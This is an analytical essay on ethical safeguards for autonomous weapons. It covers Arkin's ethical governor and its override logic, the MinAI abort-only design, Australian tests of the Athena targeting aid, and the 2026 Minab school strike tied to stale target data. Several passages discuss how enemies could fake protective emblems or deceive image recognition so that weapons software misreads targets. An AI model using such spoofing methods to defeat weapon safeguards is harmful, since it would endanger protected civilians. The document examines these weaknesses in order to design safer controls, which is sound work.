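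That second party may not be very independent. A junior operator could find it hard to refuse when the immediate superior has already asked for the release. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, objects that Arkin's governor overlooks a fundamental clash of interests, and calls the metaphor of a governor "dangerously misleading". The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, because a runaway engine might destroy itself. But a commander under pressure to destroy a target may see the ethical governor as an obstacle, and both people who can override it may answer to that commander. A second signature from outside the unit would be a better check, but it would take longer to get.

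Arkin and colleagues suggest that operators might also be able to override the "guilt" mechanism, which disables a robot's weapons after it causes more harm than predicted. They could restore the weapons before the usual review if they explicitly accepted responsibility and submitted to an external review afterwards. Doing so would be riskier than releasing a single blocked attack, because the robot has already badly underestimated civilian harm.

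### The argument from supreme emergency

The reason for letting a person overrule the block comes from Michael Walzer, whose principle of double intention also influenced how the governor searches for a weapon. As Arkin and colleagues summarise him, Walzer distinguishes four ways of treating the laws of war when obeying them is costly. People can ignore the laws whenever a calculation of benefits favours it, let them erode because the cause seems urgent, obey them whatever the consequences, or override them only when facing an "imminent catastrophe". Arkin and colleagues want robots to obey the laws whatever the consequences, while possibly allowing people to override them in a catastrophe.

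Walzer calls such a catastrophe a supreme emergency. His best-known example is Britain early in the Second World War, when it faced possible conquest by Nazi Germany and had few ways to strike back except by bombing German cities. He thought the bombing was no longer justified once Britain had strong allies and other ways to win. Walzer holds that even in a true emergency the victims keep their rights, which are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden". The soldier or statesman who overrides them must therefore bear the guilt.

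The argument has some force against a machine that nobody can overrule. Engineers cannot foresee every disaster, and if a nation's survival really depended on one forbidden attack, code written years earlier would block it. The argument also explains why the robot must not make the exception itself. A program could not bear the guilt that Walzer describes, and an exception for emergencies would be very hard to code without risking the gradual erosion he warns about.

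But Walzer's example concerned national survival, whereas the override concerns a single attack by one robot. Destroying a convoy will almost never save a country. If it would, a national leader should make the decision, rather than a drone operator and the officer one rank above. Additional Protocol I contains no general exception for supreme emergencies, so people who used the override for this purpose could expect prosecution.

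Most justified overrides would probably correct the machine's mistakes. For example, the prototype's cemetery rule leaves out the legal exceptions for sites that the enemy is using for military purposes. If fighters were firing mortars from the cemetery and the other legal conditions were met, two people could override the rule and release an attack without breaking the law, and they wouldn't need a catastrophe to justify it. Yet the proposed interface would make them acknowledge a violation, just as it would if they intended to bomb a working hospital.

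It would be clearer to ask operators to state either that the rule does not apply, and record their evidence, or that it does apply and they intend to break it. Reviewers could then check the evidence in the first case, and a designer who rejected the argument from supreme emergency could remove the second option and keep the first.

Arkin and colleagues themselves generally advise against using the release, and add that "it may be wise to omit it entirely" so that operators have no opportunity to violate the laws of war. Without the release, the system could err only by failing to fire, which would be much more acceptable for an attack drone than for a robot protecting a town or a base.

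### Who is responsible after an override

Arkin and colleagues claim that operators who override the governor turn an autonomous robot into an extension of a soldier. An autonomous robot needs no direct human involvement beyond being given its general mission, and can decide to use lethal force without a person authorising each attack. A robot acting as an extension of a soldier is under a person's direct authority, especially when it uses lethal force. Because the override puts the robot under the operators' authority, they "must accept all responsibility for their actions".

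This answers Sparrow fairly well in one type of case. Suppose the governor correctly blocks an attack on a hospital, the screen shows the reason, and two officers approve the attack anyway. The officers knew about the hospital and the rule, and the attack would not have happened without their approval. The log records what they saw and when they approved the attack, which would give investigators much better evidence than they usually get after an air strike.

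Public opinion also seems to partly follow this distinction. In the survey for Arkin's Army project, participants held the soldier most responsible for lethal errors by a robot acting as an extension of the soldier. They blamed the robot's designer 31% less for such errors than for those of an autonomous robot. However, 40% held an autonomous robot itself significantly or very significantly responsible for its errors, which suggests that some used "responsible" in a looser sense than a court would.

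The claim works less well when an attack goes wrong for a reason unrelated to the block. Imagine that the governor blocks an attack near a cemetery, and two officers override the block because they believe the enemy is firing mortars from the site. The perception system has labelled the people there as soldiers with a certainty of 0.97, but they are mourners. The officers accepted responsibility for setting aside the cemetery rule, but they relied on the machine to identify the people, so whoever built, tested or approved the perception system may share the blame. An override should not automatically clear those responsible for that system.

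Arkin and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. For attacks without an override, they trace responsibility back to the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot, because those people controlled what it "believed". They also respond to Matthias's earlier argument that operators cannot fairly answer for machines that learn, since they cannot predict what the machines will do. They propose preventing learning from changing the rules during a mission, and explaining any earlier changes to the operator before the next mission. These measures make the rules more predictable, but an operator still has no direct way to know how often the cameras and classifiers make mistakes.

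Using the stop also raises the question of responsibility, although Arkin and colleagues discuss it less. If an operator stops a robot from firing at attackers who then overrun a patrol, the operator has also made a decision that leads to deaths. The advisor can record which orders the operator set aside, but it doesn't require a second opinion. Going without that check is reasonable because the stop has to work immediately.

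### Why one override signal is dangerous

The exclusive OR creates a technical problem that Arkin and colleagues do not discuss, so the analysis here and in the comparison that follows is not theirs. Let G be the governor's setting, with 1 for permission and 0 for a block, and let V be the override, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The robot can fire if G XOR V equals 1. Switching V on therefore stops the robot from firing when G is 1 but lets it fire when G is 0. The effect of the operator's command depends on a setting that the governor can change at any moment.

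Suppose the governor has permitted an attack on a lorry when a school bus pulls up beside it. The operator sees the bus and switches on the override to stop the attack. But half a second earlier, the governor had detected the bus and changed G from 1 to 0. The operator's command then sets V to 1, so G XOR V equals 1 and the robot has permission to fire, even though the operator and the governor had each acted to stop the attack.

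Such a collision may be more common than it sounds, because the arrival of the bus causes both changes. Two unrelated changes would rarely happen within the same second. A delay in the radio link makes the problem worse, because the operator may see an old value of G and the command takes time to reach the robot. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide lists delayed and outdated data among the issues designers of unmanned systems need to address.

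The two-person rule could catch the error. When the override arrives, the software could check the current value of G, determine that the command would now allow the system to fire, and refuse it without a second authorisation. But checking once would not be enough if the override stays on. An operator might stop an attack while G is 1 and leave V switched on. If the governor detects the bus a minute later and changes G to 0, the system goes from "cannot fire" to "can fire" without anyone touching the controls. To prevent this, the software would have to repeat the two-person check whenever G changes, as well as whenever the operator acts.

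The exclusive OR can also cause the reverse error, blocking an attack that everyone agrees may proceed. Two people release a blocked attack on a mortar crew, so G is 0 and V is 1. The crew then moves away from the cemetery and the governor changes G to 1. Because V is still 1, the exclusive OR now blocks the attack. This failure is safer for people near the target, though not for anyone the mortar crew is shelling.

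The design may also conflict with itself, because Arkin and colleagues describe an override both as reversing the permission-to-fire variable, G, and as removing the particular rules that the operator has selected. If the software did both, removing the last rule that blocked the attack could make the governor set G to 1, and the reversal would then change it back to 0. Engineers would have to choose one method. Removing individual rules seems better because it leaves the others in force, whereas reversing G bypasses every check.

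Operators could avoid some of these errors by checking the governor's setting before they act. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide recommends that whoever controls an unmanned system verify its state before performing a task. This is sensible before a release, when two people should be reading the screen anyway, but it offers little protection in an emergency stop, when the operator may have only a second or two to react.

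### Separate controls for stop and release

A safer design would give each intention its own signal. Let R be 1 when two authorised people have released a blocked attack, and let S be 1 when anyone with authority has ordered a stop. The three signals produce eight cases, and the robot can fire only in those where (G OR R) AND NOT S is true. Either the governor or the two people must give permission, and nobody may have ordered a stop.

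| Governor permits (G) | Two-person release (R) | Stop (S) | Can the robot fire? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | The governor's block stands |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No | The governor and the operator both prevent the attack |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Two people have released the attack |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No | The stop defeats the release |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | The governor permits the attack |
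| 1 | 0 | 1 | No | The operator has stopped the attack |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | The governor permits the attack, so the release is unnecessary |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No | The stop defeats both permissions |

Whenever S is 1, the robot may not fire, whatever the governor does. This holds even if the bus arrives and G changes from 1 to 0 while the operator is pressing the stop control. When R is 1 and S is 0, the robot may fire, and a change in G cannot accidentally cancel the release. With the exclusive OR, neither value of the override guarantees that the robot will hold fire, because under each value the robot may fire at one of the governor's two settings.

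Separate signals also make it easier to plan for a broken radio link. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide requires an unmanned system that unexpectedly loses its link to enter a predetermined state. Engineers could program an attack drone to switch S on when this happens. For a gun defending a base against rockets, they might leave S off and cancel any release, so the governor alone decides whether the gun may fire. A dedicated stop signal also suits the guide's requirement that an authorised controller have a way to abort operations and return the system to a safe state if possible.

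The formula has a weakness, because R stays on until someone cancels it. If two people release an attack on the mortar crew and a bus then arrives, the governor's new block will have no effect. Designers could limit each release to one target, a short period and the particular rules that the two people reviewed. The bus would then trigger a rule that nobody had released, and the robot would hold fire. Arkin and colleagues already propose part of this limit, with tick boxes for individual rules. Designers would also have to decide who can cancel a stop. If the two people who released the attack could cancel another officer's stop without consulting that officer, the stop would offer little protection.

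Arkin and colleagues' table may be only a summary of the possible outcomes. Their separate procedures for stopping and releasing fire would easily fit separate controls. But an engineer who implemented the table literally, as a single switch, would build in the fault.

### Tests of the advisor

Arkin and colleagues report one feasibility test of the advisor. A team member acted as a new user, logged in and tried to start a mission. The team wanted to see whether the program displayed all the obligations and prohibitions that applied. They had implemented only part of the advisor, and the test covered the steps before a mission, not an override during one.

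The first of its two scenarios was the gathering of Taliban fighters in a cemetery. The advisor correctly displayed an obligation to fire on enemy targets and a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property. The second scenario came from a video of an American Apache helicopter attacking three insurgents who were planting a roadside bomb. The helicopter killed two and wounded the third, and the pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. For a similar drone mission, the advisor displayed the user's obligations concerning prisoners and the laws of war.

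The test showed that the program could find and display the relevant text. It did not measure whether the advice improves decisions, because the only user was an experimenter with no real decision to make. In the Apache scenario, the pilot in the video had an instruction to kill a wounded man, and may well have known from training that this was unlawful. A reminder before take-off might have helped the pilot to refuse, or might have made no difference. The test also did not examine whether two people under pressure would read the explanations or just tick the boxes, although psychologists have studied how people treat machine advice in other settings.

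Arkin and colleagues wrote that experiments were under way to test whether people with the advisor follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement more closely than people without it. In his final report to the Army in September 2009, Arkin wrote that the team had prototyped and demonstrated the advisor. The report links to a video of the advisor but lists no study of users, and the 2012 overview of the project refers readers to the 2009 work for details.

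Arkin later adapted the governor for medicine. He described to Robohub, a robotics website, an "intervening" ethical governor that helps manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers who submit a project like the military version get "little or no feedback" from the Department of Defense.

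## The case for a narrow block that is fixed before launch

Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wise to leave out the control that releases a blocked attack. The Australian researchers Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a weapon with no such control and far fewer rules. With their minimally-just AI, or MinAI, the weapon attacks only on a human order, but aborts if it detects something protected that the people who ordered the strike did not expect.

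Galliott and Scholz wrote partly in reply to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. They take the coalition to want a ban on all AI in weapons, and argue that such a ban could stop engineers from making ordinary weapons safer. Missiles and bombs already hit Red Cross facilities and religious sites. Advanced weapons have a seeker (a camera or other sensor that guides them to the target), and Galliott and Scholz ask why it could not also recognise a red cross and call off the strike.

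### What the weapon refuses to do

People choose the target and order the attack. The weapon's software adds only what Galliott and Scholz call an "elementary suppressor" of lethal action that people have started. It looks for protected symbols and locations, and for signs of surrender, which could include a radio beacon. *AI in Weapons*, their conference version of the same argument, adds that the suppressor could "potentially" cover people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight because of wounds, sickness or capture). If the weapon unexpectedly detects any of these, it abandons the target, switches to a preset "failsafe", and logs the event for review.

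These checks differ greatly in difficulty. To recognise a protected location, the weapon needs only the target's position and a list of coordinates. To identify a symbol, it needs image recognition. To recognise a surrender, its software has to interpret what a person is doing, perhaps over several seconds.

Galliott and Scholz use Arkin's governor to illustrate the opposite approach, "maximally-just" AI or MaxAI. The governor can conclude that an attack is permissible, whereas MinAI deals only with what is impermissible. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) write in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* that MaxAI could make "life and death" decisions, and MinAI only "life" decisions. MinAI also needs much less interpretation because it has no proportionality rule.

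The most important difference may be who proposes the attack. In Arkin's simulations, the robot's controller proposed each attack, so a failure of the governor could let through an attack that no person had considered. With a MinAI weapon, people have already checked and ordered a particular strike. If the software misses a red cross, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the software. This difference is the best support for Galliott and Scholz's claim that a more complex system has more opportunities to introduce fatal errors of its own.

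They conclude that armed forces have a moral duty to develop MinAI, while MaxAI is at best "supererogatory", or good but beyond what duty requires. They also present MinAI as a hedge, because they doubted that more ambitious AI would cope with war zones or fit inside a disposable weapon. The hardware part of that argument has weakened. In *Eyes at the Edge*, an interview published by Inside Unmanned Systems, Stephen Bornstein, co-founder of the Australian company Athena AI, said its software once processed one frame of 720p video per second and now processes five frames of 4K video, about 45 times as many pixels per second, on hardware of the same size. But faster hardware helps MinAI too, and a short list of prohibitions will always be easier to test than a long one.

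### Why the protected object must be unexpected

Galliott and Scholz limit the abort to protected objects and behaviour that the staff did not expect. People alone decide what to expect, and they do so during targeting. The weapon aborts if it detects anything protected in the target area that staff have not already approved.

Staff might approve an exception for two reasons. They may have good evidence that the enemy has painted a red cross on an ammunition store, or they may know about a real clinic near a lawful target and have already chosen a bomb and an angle of attack that will spare it. The weapon could abort in either case without an exception, because it cannot detect whether anyone has taken the red cross into account. The exception limits aborts to things the staff did not know about, so an abort gives them missing information and leaves the legal judgement to people.

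Under Arkin's design, two people can override the governor's block on an attack, perhaps with only seconds to decide. MinAI moves this authority to before launch, when staff may have time to check the evidence and ask a lawyer. After launch, the weapon can still block the attack, and nobody can override that block.

But the list of exceptions is as powerful as an override. If staff list every red cross in a district as an exception, the weapon will ignore them all, including one on a hospital that nobody knew about. A safer exception would cover one symbol, in one place, for a few hours. The list also shows that MinAI cannot be entirely "hard-coded", which is how Galliott and Scholz describe it. The prohibition on attacking hospitals can stay fixed for years, but hospitals open, close and move, so someone has to update their coordinates before each mission.

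### A red cross on the warehouse roof

Suppose staff order a guided bomb strike on a warehouse where they believe the enemy keeps rockets. They know about a clinic two streets away and have calculated that the bomb will not damage it, so they approve an exception for the red cross at the clinic's coordinates. They choose an empty field 500 metres from the warehouse as the failsafe.

Twelve seconds before impact, the bomb's camera gets a clear view of the warehouse and detects a red cross on the roof. The software draws one box around the building and another around the cross. Devitt and colleagues explain that if one box lies inside the other, a program can infer that the cross is probably on the building. The exception covers only the clinic, so the bomb turns towards the field.

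The staff can then investigate. If a charity moved patients into the warehouse last week, the abort prevented an attack on them based on old intelligence. If the enemy painted the cross that morning to protect the rockets, the staff have lost a bomb and some time, but they can gather more evidence, take any legal steps that apply, and send a second bomb with an exception for this roof. The second bomb would still abort if it detected an ambulance with its own red cross beside the building.

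But the second bomb could not correct a mistaken exception. If the staff wrongly conclude that the cross on the roof is false, the bomb will kill the patients. The seeker must also be able to detect the mark. Devitt and colleagues point out that many modern militaries use infrared sensors, to which a coloured symbol may not stand out.

Their paper lists the eight possible combinations of what is true, what the operator perceives and what the machine perceives. Either the operator or the machine can stop the strike.

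| Operator perceives | Machine perceives | If the target is protected | If the target is not protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | The target is spared | A lawful attack is lost |
| Protected | Not protected | The target is spared | A lawful attack is lost |
| Not protected | Protected | The target is spared | A lawful attack is lost |
| Not protected | Not protected | The attack hits a protected target | The lawful attack goes ahead |

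The machine changes the outcome only in the third row, where it either saves a hospital or blocks a lawful attack. Devitt and colleagues expect natural errors that block lawful attacks to be infrequent, but they give no figures for either outcome.

They do have evidence that people make the mistakes MinAI is meant to catch. They cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians, the vast majority through human error. Forces in Afghanistan and Yemen mistakenly attacked hospitals that had reported their locations and were on no-strike lists. Most of the hospital attacks in Yemen were short-notice strikes, and staff may check the list less carefully for those. A weapon that carried the list and checked its target's coordinates against it could have caught some of these errors without image recognition.

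### Directives for when contact is lost

A robotic submarine may be out of contact for days, far longer than the minute or so a bomb takes to fall. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander states beforehand what a system may do while nobody can intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where patients write advance care directives about the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

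Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for a directive. It would describe the system's capabilities, the conditions in which the system can operate, the missions and limits the commander authorises, and the relevant legal obligations. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also cover safety procedures, recovery of a damaged system, and the records the system must keep.

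To prepare the directive, the commander works through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They can slow down a defence against cyberattacks to examine each decision, or speed up a long undersea patrol to stay alert. During the mission, the system compares what it detects with the scenarios in the directive and takes the action the commander authorised. It sends back its records when contact returns.

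For example, a directive might allow a drone that has lost contact to attack one particular radar within the next 40 minutes, but require it to abort if it detects an unexpected red cross. MinAI's prohibitions would fit easily into such a directive. But because a directive can also authorise attacks, it can give a machine far more authority than MinAI does. Devitt claims that if an autonomous weapon is justified at all, it should have a directive that explains why and makes someone accountable. She does not argue for any particular weapon.

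Devitt acknowledges that much of the evidence suggests advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. She replies that engineers can limit a machine to a few functions, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. This removes the problem of changing wishes, but unforeseen events remain a problem, and in war an enemy is trying to cause them. A directive would be safer if the system had to hold fire in any situation the directive did not cover, at least where nobody depended on the system for defence.

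Devitt also argues that commanders cannot take moral responsibility for a directive they agreed to with only partial information. She worries about decisions becoming a "box ticking ritual", a concern that also applies to Arkin's responsibility advisor.

### What Australian teams have built and tested

Some of the early trials took place under Trusted Autonomous Systems, a government-funded defence research centre where Scholz was chief scientist. Two companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, examined whether software could recognise surrender. In examples from Devitt and colleagues, the software labelled a person with a white flag, a person with their hands behind their head, and two people with raised hands and a rifle lying apart from them. In another demonstration, open-source software found the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a military field hospital.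 These examples show that software can recognise such signs in selected images, but Devitt and colleagues do not report error rates or a test in which a weapon aborted an attack.

Athena AI, a targeting aid made by Bornstein's company, came out of the same research centre. The case study *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes its development. The project drew on MinAI from its start in 2018, and its software looks for protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of surrender or injury. It warns an operator that a person or object may not be attacked, but it does not block the attack. The team began with difficult scenarios from a former military legal officer and wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which it reviews every six months. It was still planning an independent evaluation of how well people performed with the system.

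The project also influenced a better-known work with the same title, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2021), which reports the results of a single workshop in 2019. Over 100 people attended, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2021). The report groups the ethical questions under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and provides a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan for legal and ethical assurance. Devitt, Gan and colleagues note that it is not an official position of the department. The report gives developers a way to find and record risks, but it is not evidence that MinAI works.

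Bornstein told Inside Unmanned Systems that the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian government's defence research agency, had assessed Athena in an exercise with joint terminal attack controllers, the troops who direct air strikes. Civilians and protected people changed roles during the exercise, and he said Athena led to faster and more lawful decisions. He gave no figures, and his company has an interest in the result. He also said Athena enables a "wave-off", for instance if a civilian enters the strike radius. This comes closest to MinAI's abort, although he did not say whether the weapon or a person would call off the strike.

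Independent researchers have found less benefit. *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023) reported that cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy were taking part in an experiment with Athena. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes further experiments at the academy in 2024, which used mock labels in Athena's style. The researchers showed 54 cadets, and later another 27, short clips of a person taking out a weapon, a phone or a camera, and each cadet had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct label, some had an incorrect one and some had none.

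The labels had no statistically significant effect. In one comparison using clear footage, cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with incorrect ones. With blurred footage, they did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones, probably by chance. The clips did not test red crosses or surrender, and half the labels were wrong by design, which led many cadets to stop trusting them. An advocate of MinAI could argue that an automatic abort works even if people ignore labels, but a weapon that acted on labels this inaccurate would cancel many lawful strikes.

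Devitt, who now publishes as Conroy, told a Red Cross conference that weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, but that too few people are investing in the controls that would protect civilians (Conroy, 2024, *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Conroy therefore thinks the main obstacle is not technical.

### Misused signs and deceived software

If a weapon will not strike anything marked with a red cross, an enemy has a reason to put red crosses on ammunition stores. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, the legal term for abusing an enemy's trust in protected status. They add that it may be easy to catch, because staff can use surveillance to look for new symbols, check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and then approve an exception. These replies work fairly well for a building that staff can watch for days, but less well when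 someone unrolls a red cross over a lorry after the bomb has left the aircraft, since the weapon must then abort and the lorry can drive away.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), by Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues at German military institutions, suggests making the sign harder to fake. The proposal would add radio or radar signals that a weapon can detect from far away. A neutral body such as the International Committee of the Red Cross would issue each emblem with a digital certificate and could revoke it after misuse. The certificate would prove who issued the emblem, but not what is inside the building today.

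Hinck and colleagues also acknowledge that a signal that automatically stops weapons could encourage misuse, because a cheat would gain more from it than from a painted cross. Misuse would also be harder to document, since nobody can photograph a radio signal, and a drone's operators might never learn that it had spared a target because of the signal. An enemy could also jam the signal and leave a real hospital exposed.

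People can deceive image recognition directly by altering an object's appearance so that software misreads it. Galliott and Scholz discuss conflicting experiments on altered road signs and conclude that an alteration is unlikely to work from every angle, at every distance and in all lighting, though they call for more research. They also want countries to share code and images so that researchers can find and fix weaknesses. Sharing would also help attackers, at least until the fixes reached every weapon.

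If someone tricks the software into detecting a red cross that isn't there, a lawful attack fails. If someone hides a real one, the strike goes ahead as it would have without MinAI, and the people there are no worse off unless staff checked less carefully because they trusted the weapon to catch mistakes. Devitt and colleagues propose comparing the symbol with other evidence, such as the outline of a tank underneath a red cross. That would defeat some tricks, but it would also require the software to choose between conflicting evidence, which is the kind of interpretation MinAI was meant to avoid.

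### Where an aborted bomb goes

Galliott and Scholz do not specify what the failsafe should be. Hinck and colleagues mention that, depending on its type, a weapon could destroy itself, disarm, or steer out of the protected area. Each option can cause harm. Fragments from a bomb that destroys itself may fall on a street, and a disarmed 500-pound bomb can still crash through a roof.

How far the weapon can steer away depends on how early it detects the sign. A bomb that can accelerate sideways at 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared) can shift its point of impact by about ½ × 9.8 × *t*² metres in *t* seconds. With twelve seconds left, it can shift about 700 metres, enough to reach the field in the example. With three seconds left, it can shift only 44 metres, which might take it from the warehouse to the houses across the road.

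A late abort could therefore break Galliott and Scholz's promise that MinAI will not take harmful action against protected people, because the weapon would have selected a new place to explode and harmed the people there. Staff could reduce this risk by choosing a clear failsafe area before launch and setting a time after which the bomb may only disarm. For a target in a crowded city, there may be no good failsafe area, and staff would have to consider that before approving the strike.

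### People who carry no sign

Hinck and colleagues point out that most civilians do not wear or carry a protective emblem. This is the most serious limit on MinAI, and it affects one of Galliott and Scholz's own examples of a tragedy that AI might prevent, in which a guided bomb hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. The prohibitions they list would not stop that bomb, because a passenger train has no red cross, a bridge is not usually a protected site, and nobody on board is surrendering.

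In the incidents that Devitt and colleagues discuss, people often failed to notice civilians or mistook them for fighters. A search for symbols would catch few of those errors.

Hinck and colleagues consider reversing the task, so that a weapon recognises combatants and spares everyone else. They suggest putting radio tags on all hand-held weapons and treating people without a tag as protected. This would require every manufacturer and army to take part, and the system would spare any fighter who removed the tag. They also suggest training software to distinguish fighters from wounded, surrendering or unarmed people by their posture and situation. But this would bring back much of the difficult interpretation that Galliott and Scholz wanted to avoid.

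The best reply from MinAI's proponents is that it adds to the normal targeting process rather than replacing it. Staff must still look for civilians, estimate the harm and cancel an unlawful strike. A weapon that protects only marked hospitals and people who visibly surrender is still better than one that protects nobody, provided its failsafe is sound and staff do not treat the absence of a block as evidence that no civilians are there.

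## The case for warnings without a block, and the strike on the Minab school

Galliott and Scholz leave most of the work of sparing civilians to strike planners. Software could help them earlier, by giving them better information and warning them when something looks wrong, but they would still make every decision to stop an attack. American forces already work roughly this way, and did so in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the war's first day, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab.

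### Why commanders might keep the last word

A commander often has information that the software lacks. Suppose the enemy parks a rocket launcher in the yard of a school on the no-strike list. The commander has live video of the yard, a report that the school closed a month ago, and intelligence that the launcher will fire within minutes. The software has only the list. If it blocks the attack, two officers may have to read its explanation and lift the block, and the rockets could hit a town in the meantime. If it only warns, the commander can weigh the warning against the other information and fire at once.

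Warnings also make false alarms less disruptive. In an invented example, staff plan 1,000 strikes, 10 of them unlawful, and a program flags 90% of the unlawful strikes and 5% of the lawful ones. It correctly flags 9 strikes and wrongly flags about 50. A block that nobody could lift would cancel all 50 lawful strikes. With a warning, someone has to check about 59 strikes, which at 20 minutes each would take one analyst about 20 hours, or five analysts about four.

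A false warning delays a lawful attack by minutes instead of preventing it, as a false block would, so designers can make warnings more sensitive than blocks. They can also use warnings for vaguer rules. Letting a program decide what counts as "excessive" harm would be reckless, but it could usefully flag forty expected deaths as high for an attack on one lorry.

Commanders are also accountable for the result. If a machine can block unlawful attacks, a commander may treat any attack it doesn't block as permitted and blame the machine afterwards. Staff can misread the absence of a warning in the same way, but once they receive one, there is a record of who knew about the problem and who decided to go ahead.

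These arguments are strongest against a block that nobody can lift, such as MinAI's. A block with an override is more like a warning, because in both cases a person can examine the problem and let the attack proceed. The main difference is that if nobody examines the problem, the attack goes ahead after a warning but not after a block. So the case for warnings depends on commanders having the time and the will to act on them.

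### How American staff check a planned target

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy sites. Each has an identifying number, and an assigned agency must keep its entry up to date, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Someone nominates a site as a target, legal advisers review the nomination, and a commander approves it. That commander is usually a three-star officer, though decisions on more sensitive targets can go to someone more senior.

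Reviewers normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes.

Specialists in civilian harm work alongside the planners, helping commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up no-strike lists, which include schools and religious and cultural sites (NPR, via WYSU, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) credits American forces with improving their procedures in recent years, such as by using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target is lawful before anyone approves the strike. But Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had cut the specialist teams by 90%, according to NPR.

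Referring strikes with a high estimate of civilian harm to a higher commander is a sensible way to use senior commanders' limited time, but it works only if the estimate is roughly right.

All these checks rely heavily on what the database records about a site. If an entry describes a school as a naval building, nobody has a reason to put it on the no-strike list. The estimate may then include few or no civilians, so the expected harm would give nobody a reason to refer the strike to a higher authority.

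### What Maven does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to the huge volume of video from its drones. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, reports that Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and that the data company Palantir replaced it. The name "Maven" now covers both the algorithms that detect people and vehicles in images and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's program for combining many streams of data on one screen.

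The Smart System lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti reports that this can cut hours or days of work to minutes. The Washington Post reported that, during planning for the Iran war, the system suggested targets, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that it helped choose the weapons. The system also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to search and summarise documents. Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026).

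Maven provides information and recommendations, and people approve the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

American and Israeli forces struck Iran at a new speed. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek article, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day's strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of the targets in advance, so the average does not show how long a commander had to consider each one. But somebody had to check the whole list before the war began, and a longer list leaves less time for each target.

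### How the school stayed in the target database

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post used satellite images to date many of the changes at the site. Information about others comes from Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary of a CNN report of 7 July. In a letter to the Pentagon that month, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited press reports of an analyst's note from 2019.

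| Date | What changed or what someone noticed |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the base are in the same compound |
| 2015–2016 | New walls and separate entrances divide the school from the base |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible |
| 2019 | An American analyst notes that the site appears to have become a school |
| 2022 | More walls separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it |
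| December 2025 | A satellite image shows dozens of children in the schoolyard |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school |

The analyst recorded the 2019 note in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database, so the database entry did not change. American staff then reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth that they had kept revalidating the school as a military target, and asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns.

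The later reviews are harder to explain than the missing connection. A reviewer who compared old and new images could have noticed the walls and the playground, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Perhaps the reviewers started from the existing entry and looked mainly for evidence that the base was still there, which it was. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

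The database, which CNN's sources identified as the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and relies on people typing in data. The Pentagon was replacing it with a platform called MARS that uses AI, but was years behind schedule. As the war approached, analysts could not update every record, so they began with moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to American forces. They gave fixed facilities a lower priority, and some of those records, including the one for the base beside the school, were more than ten years old.

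### The warnings and the approval

According to CNN's sources, both the old database and MARS flagged information that needed updating before use. Staff also received automatic warnings that intelligence on certain targets was years out of date and should be revalidated. A senior officer had to approve each target before it could go on a strike list, and senior commanders approved the lists despite the warnings.

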